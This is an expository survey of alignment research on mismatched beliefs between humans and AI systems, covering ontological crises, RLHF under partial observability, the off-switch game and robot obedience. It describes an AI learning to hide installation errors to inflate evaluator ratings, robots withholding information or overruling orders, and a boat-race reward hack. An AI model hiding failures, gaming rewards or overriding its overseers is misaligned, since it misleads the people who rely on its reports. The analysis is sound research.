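Sometimes there is no function f, because the two models divide up the world in different ways. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic objects. De Blanc's agent replaces its own model, but the same problem arises if the old model is the human's and the new one is the robot's.

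His procedure applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Both models must have the same actions and observations. The procedure looks for a map φ that gives, for each new state, a probability for each old state. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ in the other direction and tries to choose the two maps so that each model can simulate the other. Starting from a new state, φ translates it into old states, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates the prediction back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the translated states should lead to the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by KL divergence, adds them up, and uses a computer to adjust φ and ψ to make the total small.

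In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four cells and discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. In the best of ten runs, the computer matched the new ends with the old ends, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, that goal carries over unchanged.

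Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same map gives the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That is right if the agent wanted to be second from the right, but if it wanted to be third from the left, the middle cell should get 1. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the structure of the models isn't enough to determine which goal the agent had.

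The method also arbitrarily gives every mismatch equal weight, however important it is to the goal. The computer found several solutions that it couldn't improve by small adjustments, and these might translate the same goal differently. Because each new utility is an average of old ones, it can never fall outside their range. If the woman at the drinks machine rates every outcome she knows between 0 and 1, no map can give contaminated coffee −100. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

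### Goals about things that may not exist

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that this difficulty affects most of what people want. They care about friends, trees and cars, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables, and a person's latent variables are part of her own model of the world. Yet she cares about the things themselves rather than her estimates of them. For example, she wants strangers she will never meet to actually be happy.

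Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that plans with her model will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts, but if it plans with a better model, her goal refers to nothing in that model. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world.

Asking for feedback doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in its news reports, but she may miss killings that no picture shows. The AI could then learn to prefer unreported killings to reported ones. Her behavior reveals even less about how much she values the happiness of people her choices never affect.

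Some concepts should be easier to translate than ghosts. Trees resemble one another, so examining one helps to predict what another will be like, and even an alien might find the concept useful. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions for one case. Suppose the human and the robot make the same predictions about two observable things, but explain the connection between them by different latent variables. The human's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

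- Once its value is known, neither observable provides any further information about the other.
- Either observable is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can find it by measuring either of two distant portions of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one portion from the details of the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is always a function of whatever variable the robot uses, as long as the robot's variable also fully explains the connection between the two observables. They also prove that no other kind of variable has this guarantee without further assumptions. The robot might use either observable as its explanation, so a variable that is certain to translate must be a function of each one separately. If a variable nearly meets the conditions, the translation is nearly exact.

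This would solve de Blanc's temperature problem in principle, though proving that a translation exists is easier than finding it. But the theorem requires the human and the robot to make the same predictions about the two observables, so it covers differences in concepts but not false expectations about those observables. Many things people value also seem to fail the second condition. As Wentworth noted in the earlier essay, a smile can be a grimace, so a single glimpse may not reveal whether someone is happy.

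### Whether there is a complete reward to recover

In *Learning "Known" Information When the Information Is Not Actually Known*, Stuart Armstrong questions the assumption, shared by assistance games and all these translations, that the human knows her true reward function. He suggests that she may instead have many partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each and no complete reward function behind them. *Partial preferences and models* gives the example of deciding whether to run or walk. A person might consider her health, how tired she is and how she will look, or only the monster behind her. Either way, she compares running with walking while imagining that the rest of the world stays the same.

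Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and confirms it when the AI asks if she is sure. If the AI assumes she knows her reward function, it will probably set about making as much money as it can. If it assumes she answered from a simplified picture of the world, it will ask about cases where money comes without the things that usually accompany it, such as whether she would still want it if she couldn't buy anything and everyone despised her.

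A defender of assistance games could reply that a robot with sensible starting assumptions would doubt that anyone wants money for its own sake, so it would keep asking too. That works for money because designers already know why people want it, but it works less well for questions nobody has considered. The woman at the drinks machine will object to descaling fluid once she knows what it is. But if a robot asks whether it should keep talking to her grandchildren in her voice after she dies, she may have to make up her mind on the spot, and her answer may depend on how the robot describes the idea. There may have been no value of θ for the robot to estimate before it asked.

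The Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, describes Armstrong's alternative, in which an AI would identify a person's partial preferences and combine them into an "adequate" utility function. The designers would have to build in the assumptions and the method for combining the preferences, including what to do when two of them conflict.

### When hiding information helps

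A person may understand how water tanks work and still be unable to see inside this one. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) adds this limitation to the standard game. After each step, the human receives an observation o_H and the robot an observation o_R, with probability O(o_H, o_R | s′, a_H, a_R). Each then acts on its own history of observations and actions.

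The researchers ask whether a robot that fully shares the human's goal would ever hide information from her. They say an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give her more information. A person who decides alone and uses information well never does worse, on average, by having more of it, but the effect of more information is less simple when there are two players.

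In one example, a human has to install one of ten versions of a software package. She can see which versions are available but not which will work with the rest of her system. The robot knows which will work, but all it can do is remove versions from her list. The best policy is to remove the ones that won't work, and Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires the robot to interfere with what the human sees in this way. But if the human knows the robot's policy, the shortened list is more informative than the full one. They prove that some optimal pair always avoids interference when it is judged by what the human can infer from knowing the robot's whole policy. The robot doesn't need to remove anything if it can tell her what it knows, or if it sees nothing that she doesn't.

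A robot may also hide something to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the robot wants to know if she generally prefers machines with graphics processors. If she picks the better computer for her present job, her choice won't reveal this. The robot can find out by making one of the computers look as if it has a graphics processor. Here too, the robot no longer has this reason to interfere if the two can communicate freely.

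The remaining reason is human error. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a summary would tell her only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she does slightly better with the summary:

| What she reads | Chance that she chooses correctly | Average reward |
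|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Full manual | 73% if the better setting is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |

The result arises because people in the Boltzmann model make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the manual reveals when little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues attribute it to a longer document being easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. The calculation also doesn't establish whether real people would do better with the summary.

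All this assumes the human knows the rules of the game. If she also knows the robot's policy, she can allow for what it might be hiding, so interference makes her less certain without giving her false beliefs. Someone who doesn't know the robot edits the list will still install a working version, but she will think the others are unavailable and may tell a colleague so.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

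The assistant in these games already plays optimally, whereas *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an AI learns from people who can't see everything it does. The paper analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI to do what people rate highly or prefer in comparisons. In their model, the evaluator considers the sequences of events that could have produced what she saw, and judges by their average value, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Running RLHF as though she saw everything trains the AI to make its work look good to her.

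One of their examples is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. To put numbers on a version of it, suppose a successful installation is worth 6, skipping the job is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because nobody knows to fix it. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success looks the same whether or not the AI hides errors. If the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance the AI hid a failure and an 80 percent chance it skipped the job, so she values the empty log at −1.2.

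| Policy | Real value | Value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Skip the job | 0 | −1.2 |

RLHF therefore teaches the AI to hide errors. To prevent this, the human would have to believe that more than 83 percent of empty logs result from hidden failures.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the AI makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, and looks better as a result. The opposite failure is overjustification, where the AI does so much to correct her underestimates that its work suffers. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if RLHF favors a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the favored policy must show at least one of these failures,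 provided that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.

Telling the learner exactly what the evaluator believes helps, but it may not be enough. Her feedback determines only the average value of events she can't tell apart. In the installation example, a success looks the same to her whether or not the AI was set to hide errors. A reward function can therefore fit her feedback even if it gives an enormous value to success with error hiding on, as long as it lowers the value of success with error hiding off to compensate. This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the example of the two snacks that came from one button. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. A learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck.

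Lang and colleagues prove that, if no such ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result about wrong dynamics depends on a similar condition.

### Modeling what the evaluator thought she saw

Nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log file. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré therefore extend the analysis in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* to evaluators who think in terms of features, such as whether a program runs and whether it is secure. Her score for a piece of work is

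score = Σ (how much of a feature she believes is present) × (how much she values it)

Suppose the human reviews two working programs with the same security hole. She notices the hole in the first and scores that program −7, but misses it in the second and gives that one a 3. Given what she noticed, a learner can subtract one score from the other and infer that a hole is worth −10 to her. It can then correct the second program's score to −7.

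If she had missed the hole in both programs, her scores would contain no information about how she values security, and even a reward function that favored holes would fit them. Lang and Forré prove that a learner can recover her values if the real features of anything the AI might do can be written as a weighted combination of the features she believed the examples had. She can misjudge some examples, as long as the learner knows how she misjudged them and the other examples supply the missing information.

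In practice, no one has a list of the features that a person thinks in. Lang and Forré prove that a different list will work if the person's features, and her beliefs about them, are weighted sums of the features on that list. They suggest taking the list from the internal representations of large AI models, where researchers have found many concepts that people recognize, but leave the experiments to future work. A longer list can leave more ambiguity about what she values, so the learner may need more varied examples. The list might well include descaling fluid, but the woman at the drinks machine has never knowingly judged a cup that contained any, so her past scores don't rule out that she likes it. Somebody would still have to show her such a cup and tell her what was in it.

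## Who should decide when principal and agent hold different beliefs?

If the woman at the drinks machine orders the cup with descaling fluid in it, the robot should refuse. If she tells it to throw a cup away because she saw something fall in, and the robot saw nothing, it should obey. In both cases she and the robot want the same thing but disagree about what will happen, and the disagreement alone doesn't show the robot which of them is wrong.

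### The same goal and different forecasts

Economists study a similar problem in principal-agent models. In the standard version, which von Thadden and Zhao set out in *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (2012), an employer can't observe a worker's effort a, so he offers a wage w(x) that depends on her output x. He has to

maximize over w and a: E[x − w(x) | a]

subject to: a maximizes E[V(w(x)) | a] − C(a), and this maximum is at least u

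V is the worker's satisfaction from a wage, C is her disutility from effort, and u is what she could get elsewhere. Under the common-prior assumption, the employer and the worker calculate all these averages from the same probabilities of each output at each level of effort. *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a blog post, notes that models usually make this assumption and that it matters a great deal, because people with different priors can easily disagree. If the employer and the worker disagree, his probabilities belong in the first line and hers in the second, just as T_R and T_H serve different purposes in an assistance game.

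Suppose an owner and a manager are opening a café, and each will get 50 if it succeeds. The chance of success is the manager's effort e, from 0 to 1, times the chance that they have chosen the right site. Effort costs him 25e². If he thinks the site is right with probability q, he maximizes his expected payoff, 50eq − 25e², by setting e equal to q. The owner gives the station a 60 percent chance of being the right site and the harbor 40 percent, while the manager gives the station 20 percent and the harbor 80 percent.

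| | Owner insists on the station | Manager chooses the harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of success, by the owner's beliefs | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Chance of success, by the manager's beliefs | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Owner's expected share, by her beliefs | 6 | 16 |
| Owner's expected share, by the manager's beliefs | 2 | 32 |

The owner thinks the harbor is the worse site, but by her own beliefs she should still let the manager choose it. In Van den Steen's model in *The Limits of Authority*, an agent with different priors works harder when he is in control because he thinks his own decisions are better than the principal's. This result requires that effort pay off more when the decision is right. Delegating also makes coordination harder. If the owner had two cafés that needed the same menu, two managers with different opinions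 couldn't both choose the menu they preferred.

In the café example, the manager is 80 percent sure of the harbor, so the owner should keep control only if she is more than 80 percent sure of the station. Control therefore goes to whoever is more confident, whether or not that person is right. If the harbor's real chance of being the right site is only 10 percent, the café has an 8 percent chance of success if the owner delegates and an 18 percent chance if she insists on the station.

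A trial that revealed the right site would help both. Each would then expect the manager to put in full effort, and the owner's expected share would rise from 16 to 50. Each also expects the trial to prove them right, the owner with probability 0.6 and the manager with probability 0.8.

Unlike a robot, a human might slack when she dislikes a plan. Suppose a robot takes the owner's place and advises someone on an exercise program that she has to carry out herself. With the same numbers, the robot does better by letting her follow the program she believes in, even if the robot's own probabilities are correct.

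### When one side has not thought of something

A principal and agent with different priors must still have the same possibilities in mind. Von Thadden and Zhao drop this requirement. In their model, the worker may not realize that she can choose her level of effort, in which case she works at a default level out of habit.

Suppose a technician's repairs succeed 80 percent of the time if she is careful and 60 percent if she is careless, and each success is worth 200 to her employer. Her satisfaction is the square root of her wage, minus 1 if she is careful, and another job would give her a satisfaction of 9. If she is careful out of habit, a flat wage of 100 is enough to keep her. Once she realizes that she could be careless, a flat wage gives her no reason to take care. To keep her careful, the employer then has to pay 121 for a success and 36 for a failure. This averages 104, which is 4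 more than the flat wage, because he has to compensate her for a risk she dislikes.

| Technician | Average wage | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful by habit, unaware of the choice | 100 | 60 |
| Careless by habit, unaware of the choice | 81 | 39 |
| Aware of the choice, with a bonus for success | 104 | 56 |

The employer should therefore explain the choice to the careless technician and say nothing to the careful one. Von Thadden and Zhao prove more generally that the employer leaves the worker unaware when her default effort is close enough to the ideal, and makes her aware when it is much too low or much too high. If he can't tell aware workers from unaware ones, the aware ones will take the flat wage and do less. He therefore keeps quiet when most workers are unaware, and may tell everyone when few are unaware.

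Silence doesn't harm the technician in this example, since her payoff is 9 either way, but it can harm people buying insurance. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) studies an insurer who knows of more kinds of damage than the buyer does. In one example, an object worth 1,000 will suffer damage of either 100 with probability 0.99 or 900 with probability 0.01. The buyer has thought only of the smaller damage. An insurer who doesn't mention the larger damage can charge her 100 to cover the smaller one and make an average profit of 1.

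If the insurer mentions the larger damage, the buyer has to guess how likely it is. If she guesses 99 percent, she will pay about 896 for full cover that actually costs him 108 on average. But under her new beliefs, he is making only about 4 and could have made 99 by saying nothing, so she ought to wonder why he told her. Filiz-Ozbay proves that even when the buyer must hold beliefs under which the offer makes sense for the insurer, there is always an equilibrium in which he leaves her unaware. In some cases, he does not disclose everything in any equilibrium that meets this requirement.

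Competition can encourage disclosure. With several insurers, there is always an equilibrium in which all of them disclose every kind of damage and charge a fair price, although in some cases insurers can still stay silent. Disclosure can also be fuller when the customer knows more to begin with. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find that a financial expert tells an investor about every possible state of the world if the investor is already aware of many of them, but otherwise reveals only some or none.

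Being unaware of something is different from thinking it impossible. A buyer who is sure that a flood can't happen will pay nothing extra for flood cover, but one who has never thought of floods may pay extra as soon as she reads the word in a policy. So a robot that asks a person about something she hasn't thought of can change her beliefs, even if the question is meant only to find out what she prefers.

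The principal can also be the unaware party, as in a procurement problem that Francetich and Schipper (2025) analyze. This is closer to the position of a person using an AI system that knows of options she has never considered. A robot that truly shares her reward has no profit to protect by keeping quiet about them. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that any gap between a robot's stated reward and what people want puts the two sides in a strategic game. A shopping assistant that earns a commission has much the same reasons to keep quiet as the insurer.

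### Deferring to a human with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument for letting the human decide. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value, U, to the human. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the human, who knows U, choose between allowing it and switching the robot off.

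Suppose the robot thinks U, the action's value to the human, is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the robot asks first, the human allows the action when U is 10 and stops it when U is −10, so asking is worth 7 on average. Asking is better because the robot learns about U from the human's decision, without any penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

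The argument requires her to judge the action by its real value. To see what happens when she doesn't, let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

gain = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

Here π′ is the rate at which her approval rises with the action's value. The right-hand term is what the robot would lose if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, switched it off equally often. Deferring can be worthwhile only if her approval rises, on average, with the action's real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an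 off switch.

Modeling the human as Boltzmann-rational allows for random mistakes, but a false belief can be worse. Suppose a woman supervising a robotic delivery cart wrongly believes that a tunnel floods. She will veto every trip through it, however valuable. Since her approval doesn't depend on the trip's value, U, the robot can't learn anything about U from her veto.

Suppose the person at the drinks machine mixes up the two buttons. The robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she wants coffee, and it proposes pressing the right button, which gives coffee. She will veto this if she wants coffee and allow it if she wants tea. With the same values of 10 and −10, deferring to her is worth −3, which is worse than switching off. The robot can avoid this by asking whether she wants coffee instead of whether it should press the right button. Then her mistake about the buttons doesn't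 matter, and asking is worth 7 again. People are often better judges of outcomes than of the steps that lead to them, so to get useful supervision, a robot should describe its plans by their outcomes where it can.

Many mistakes fall between these extremes. If the human misjudges the proposed action with probability ε, whatever its real value, asking her is worth 10 × (0.7 − ε). That is better than acting without asking when ε is below 0.3, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the robot should defer to her if she is wrong less often than it is.

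### What obedience costs

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human makes one choice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) instead studies a robot that receives an order at every step, learns about the human's goal from her orders, and decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that always obeying is best only if the human always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it starts to follow her orders only when they are right. The more errors she makes, the more it eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

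In these theorems, a human is rational if she gives the best order for the world as it is. Someone who reasons perfectly from a false belief therefore doesn't count as rational, and a robot could in principle do better than obey her. But the theorems also assume that the robot knows how her orders depend on her goal. Most of the analysis uses a simplified game in which one step has no effect on the next, so the human can't be wrong about what an action will lead to later.

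The drinks machine shows what can happen when the robot doesn't know that the human has a false belief. In the earlier example, the woman wanted coffee but pressed left three times, which convinced the robot, at odds of about 400 to 1, that she wanted tea. Three orders to press left would have the same effect. Suppose she then moves to a machine with clear labels and orders coffee. One correct order lowers the odds only to 55 to 1, so the robot overrules her and makes tea. It overrules her second order too, and after the third it is undecided. A robot that obeyed her would have made coffee from the second machine every time.

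Milli and colleagues examine a related error, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot judges routes only by time and distance, and its owner keeps choosing smoother roads because a passenger is ill. The robot interprets her orders as mistakes and obeys her less than it should. In their simulations, robots that lacked relevant features sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary at first but still learned to do as well as possible, so a designer who isn't sure which features matter should include more rather than fewer.

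They also compare ways of learning from orders. A robot that adopts whichever goal best fits the orders so far, without using a prior, is at least as likely as any other learner of this kind to follow the first order. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how often the human makes mistakes. The robot that performs best when its model is correct has neither advantage.

This gives the robot a way to detect that something is missing. It obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A robot with a good enough model nearly always would. If it would have refused too many, it goes on obeying. In simulations, this check improved the results of robots that lacked features without worsening the results of the others. But the check can catch only orders that no goal in the robot's model would explain. An order to press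 left makes sense for someone who wants tea, so the robot at the drinks machine would pass the check.

In Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the human may not know which option is best either, and she learns as the robot tries the options she orders. The two can learn as efficiently as possible if she uses her orders purely as a code for what she has found out. If the robot reads the code differently from how she meant it, they can do arbitrarily badly.

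### When the robot may be the one who is wrong

So far, we have mostly assumed that the robot's probabilities are correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by having Nature draw the action's value from a probability distribution, as though both players knew the odds. A real robot's distribution comes from its designers and its training, and may be wrong.

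In the earlier example, the action is worth either 10 or −10. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure the action is good, but actions like this turn out well only 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that the human misjudges 10 percent of them.

| | By the robot's estimate | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 9 | 4 |
| Ask | 8.5 | 6 |

The robot decides not to ask, and loses an average of 2 each time. Its reasoning and its estimate of her error rate were correct, but it misjudged its own error rate. As in Demski's example of the disputed plan, the robot's confidence is not a good reason to overrule her.

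A well-designed robot should allow for its own errors, in which case it would be 70 percent sure and would ask. But the hardest errors to allow for are those its model cannot represent. Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and an underconfident one is not much use, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

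A record of earlier disagreements would be better evidence of who is right than either side's confidence. If the human and the robot have disagreed about road closures 20 times and the robot was right in 18 of them, she has good reason to let it choose the route. But the record is weak evidence about other subjects, and it will have gaps, because when she stops the robot, nobody may ever find out what would have happened.

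The stakes matter as well as the error rates. If a bad action loses 100 instead of 10, even the robot that is 95 percent sure will estimate that acting is worth 4.5 and asking is worth about 8. A robot should therefore ask before doing something irreversible, even when it is confident. The same reasoning can favor leaving the decision to the robot when handing over control is the dangerous choice, as in a car halfway through a turn.

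Even if the human has the last word, she may not really be deciding. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. A person with an off switch has formal authority over the robot, but if everything she knows about its plans comes from the robot, the robot has much of the real authority. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal can sometimes gain by staying uninformed, because an agent who expects an informed principal to intervene has less reason to find things out. The off-switch game doesn't include this effect, because its robot spends no effort learning about the world.

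### Filling gaps that neither side foresaw

All these calculations compare beliefs that at least one side already has, but sometimes neither side has considered the situation that arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts, which almost never cover everything. People can't think of every contingency, writing them all down costs too much, and a court can't check some of them. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later or want a court to settle any dispute. A designer of reward functions faces similar limits. For example, OpenAI once rewarded an AI system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets instead of finishing the race.

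One lesson from economics is to give control to the party whose unplanned decisions most affect the joint result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a more useful lesson in law. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that contracts contain implied terms, and that a court, her employer or her neighbors would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded for each box would knock the vase over.

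The robot can't solve this with a fixed rule about vases or about leaving things undisturbed. If the boxes contain supplies for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots to learn to predict what a community would consider wrong in each new situation, and to count such wrongs against an action. They present this as a conjecture and a research program, and don't test it.

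Norms of this kind can also help settle who decides. If a courier finds the bridge closed, most customers expect him to take the tunnel without calling them. They don't expect him to open the parcel, or to deliver it to someone he thinks needs it more. A robot that had learned these expectations would know which decisions people usually leave to a helper, without working out each time whose model of the world is better. It would have less guidance where the technology is too new for people to have formed expectations.

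A community's norms also depend on what its members believe about the world. In another version of the example, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. A robot that follows the community's judgment will walk around the vase, even if its own model predicts that only the delay could harm the patients.

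## By whose beliefs should help be judged?

Deciding who makes the final decision doesn't determine what counts as help. Suppose a robot knows a woman's goals and beliefs exactly, and she has left a choice to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a human and an AI with the same tastes may still decide differently if their beliefs differ. The robot has to judge its options by someone's beliefs, and the best option may depend on whose beliefs it uses.

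### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill discussed a case of this kind in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill generally opposed forcing people to do things for their own good, but he thought that anyone could seize this man and turn him back. He argued that this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

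If the bridge is only risky, Mill allows a warning and nothing more, unless the man is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think. Mill argues that only the man can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. Suppose the bridge has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, and a fall is worth −90. Crossing is worth −10 on average to a man who gains 10 by reaching the other side, but 22 to a man who gains 50 because his child is ill there. A stranger can't tell which man he is looking at. If the bridge is certain to collapse, the stranger doesn't need to know, because neither man should cross.

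A robot that has learned the man's reward function can tell the two apart, so it lacks the stranger's main reason for only warning him. Another of Mill's reasons was that leaving people to themselves is better than controlling them, other things being equal. He also thought that informing people takes nothing away from them. The law may require a label on poison, because the buyer can't wish not to know what it is, but requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would keep the poison from people with good uses for it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, similarly treats correcting a misinformed user as support for her agency, since she may otherwise act against her own goals.

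### Four standards and one river

The views on what a robot should do are based on different standards for judging help. Let U be the woman's reward function, and let P_H and P_R be the probabilities that she and the robot assign to each outcome s of an action a.

| Standard | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Robot's beliefs | Maximize Σ_s P_R(s given a) U(s) |
| Her own beliefs | Maximize Σ_s P_H(s given a) U(s) |
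| Informed wants | Maximize Σ_s P_R(s given a) U_I(s), where U_I is the reward function she would have if she knew what the robot knows |
| Every reasonable belief | Prefer a to b only if a has at least as high an expected U under every reasonable P, and a higher one under at least one |

Suppose the human wants to get home across a river, and the robot can take her by an old bridge, a ferry or a long road. She thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing. The robot has read the inspection report and puts the chance at 20 percent. A safe crossing is worth 10 to her and a collapse −90, so the bridge is worth 10 − 100q if the chance of collapse is q. The ferry is worth 6 and the road 4. She doesn't know that the ferry's owner has stopped paying the crew. She has never considered how crews are treated when choosing a route, so her present reward function doesn't reflect it. If she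 knew, the ferry would be worth only 3 to her.

| Route | By her own beliefs | By the robot's beliefs | By her informed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9 | −10 | −10 |
| Ferry | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Road | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot should take the bridge if it goes by her beliefs, the ferry if it goes by its own, and the road if it goes by what she would want if she were informed. Suppose every chance of collapse q from 1 to 20 percent counts as reasonable. The ferry beats the road at every value in that range. The bridge beats the ferry when q is below 4 percent and loses to it when q is higher, so reasonable beliefs disagree about which of those two is better. Requiring all reasonable beliefs to agree therefore rules out only the road, the route she would choose if she were informed.

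Judging help by the person's own beliefs risks sending her across an unsafe bridge. Policy alignment uses this standard, but it would still avoid the bridge if she trusted inspection reports.

The robot's beliefs and her informed wants lead to different routes only because learning about the crew would change what she cares about. If the objection was already part of her reward function, like the missing penalty for climbing on the dining table, the two standards agree on the road. Learning about the bridge's strength changes only what she expects to happen, so it doesn't raise this issue.

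A warning removes most of the disagreement. If she believes the robot's report of a 20 percent risk, the ferry is best by her own beliefs as well as the robot's. If it also tells her about the crew, she will want the road, which will then be best by all four standards. The choice of standard matters most in the situation Mill described, where there is no time to explain, or when she doesn't believe the explanation.

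### When people agree for opposite reasons

A robot that serves several people can't always rely on one of them to have the right beliefs. Economists have studied how to judge a plan when the people it affects disagree about what will happen and nobody knows who is right. Their usual test is the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997, published in 2015), Mongin objects using another example of a bridge. It would connect a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbor, and an international organization will pay for it if the people agree. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and end the old way of life, and they would welcome that change. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the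 bridge, but Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organization no reason to build it. He calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference without sharing the reasons for it.

Mongin also describes a theorem that makes the Pareto principle harder to keep. Suppose an observer combines the preferences of people who differ in both their probabilities and their values. If she respects every unanimous preference and meets the consistency requirements of standard decision theory, she must take either her probabilities or her values from a single person. Under a slightly stronger version of the Pareto principle, no such observer can exist. Mongin notes that most writers respond by giving up the principle and keeping the consistency requirements.

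*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) keeps the principle but adds a condition. It compares two trades. In one, Alice swaps her banana for Bob's apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. In the other, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to end up with $1.33. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while a difference in tastes doesn't mean that anyone is wrong.

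Their criterion, no-betting Pareto dominance, has two parts. Everyone must prefer the change by their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief that, if shared, would make them all prefer it. The oil bet fails the second part because Ann expects to gain only if a high price is more likely than not, and Bill only if it is less likely than not. A start-up deal can pass even though the founder puts the chance of success at 90 percent and the investor puts it at 30 percent. The investor risks $1 million to gain $4.5 million, so he expects to profit if the chance of success is above about 18 percent. The founder risks nothing and would also expect to gain at those odds.

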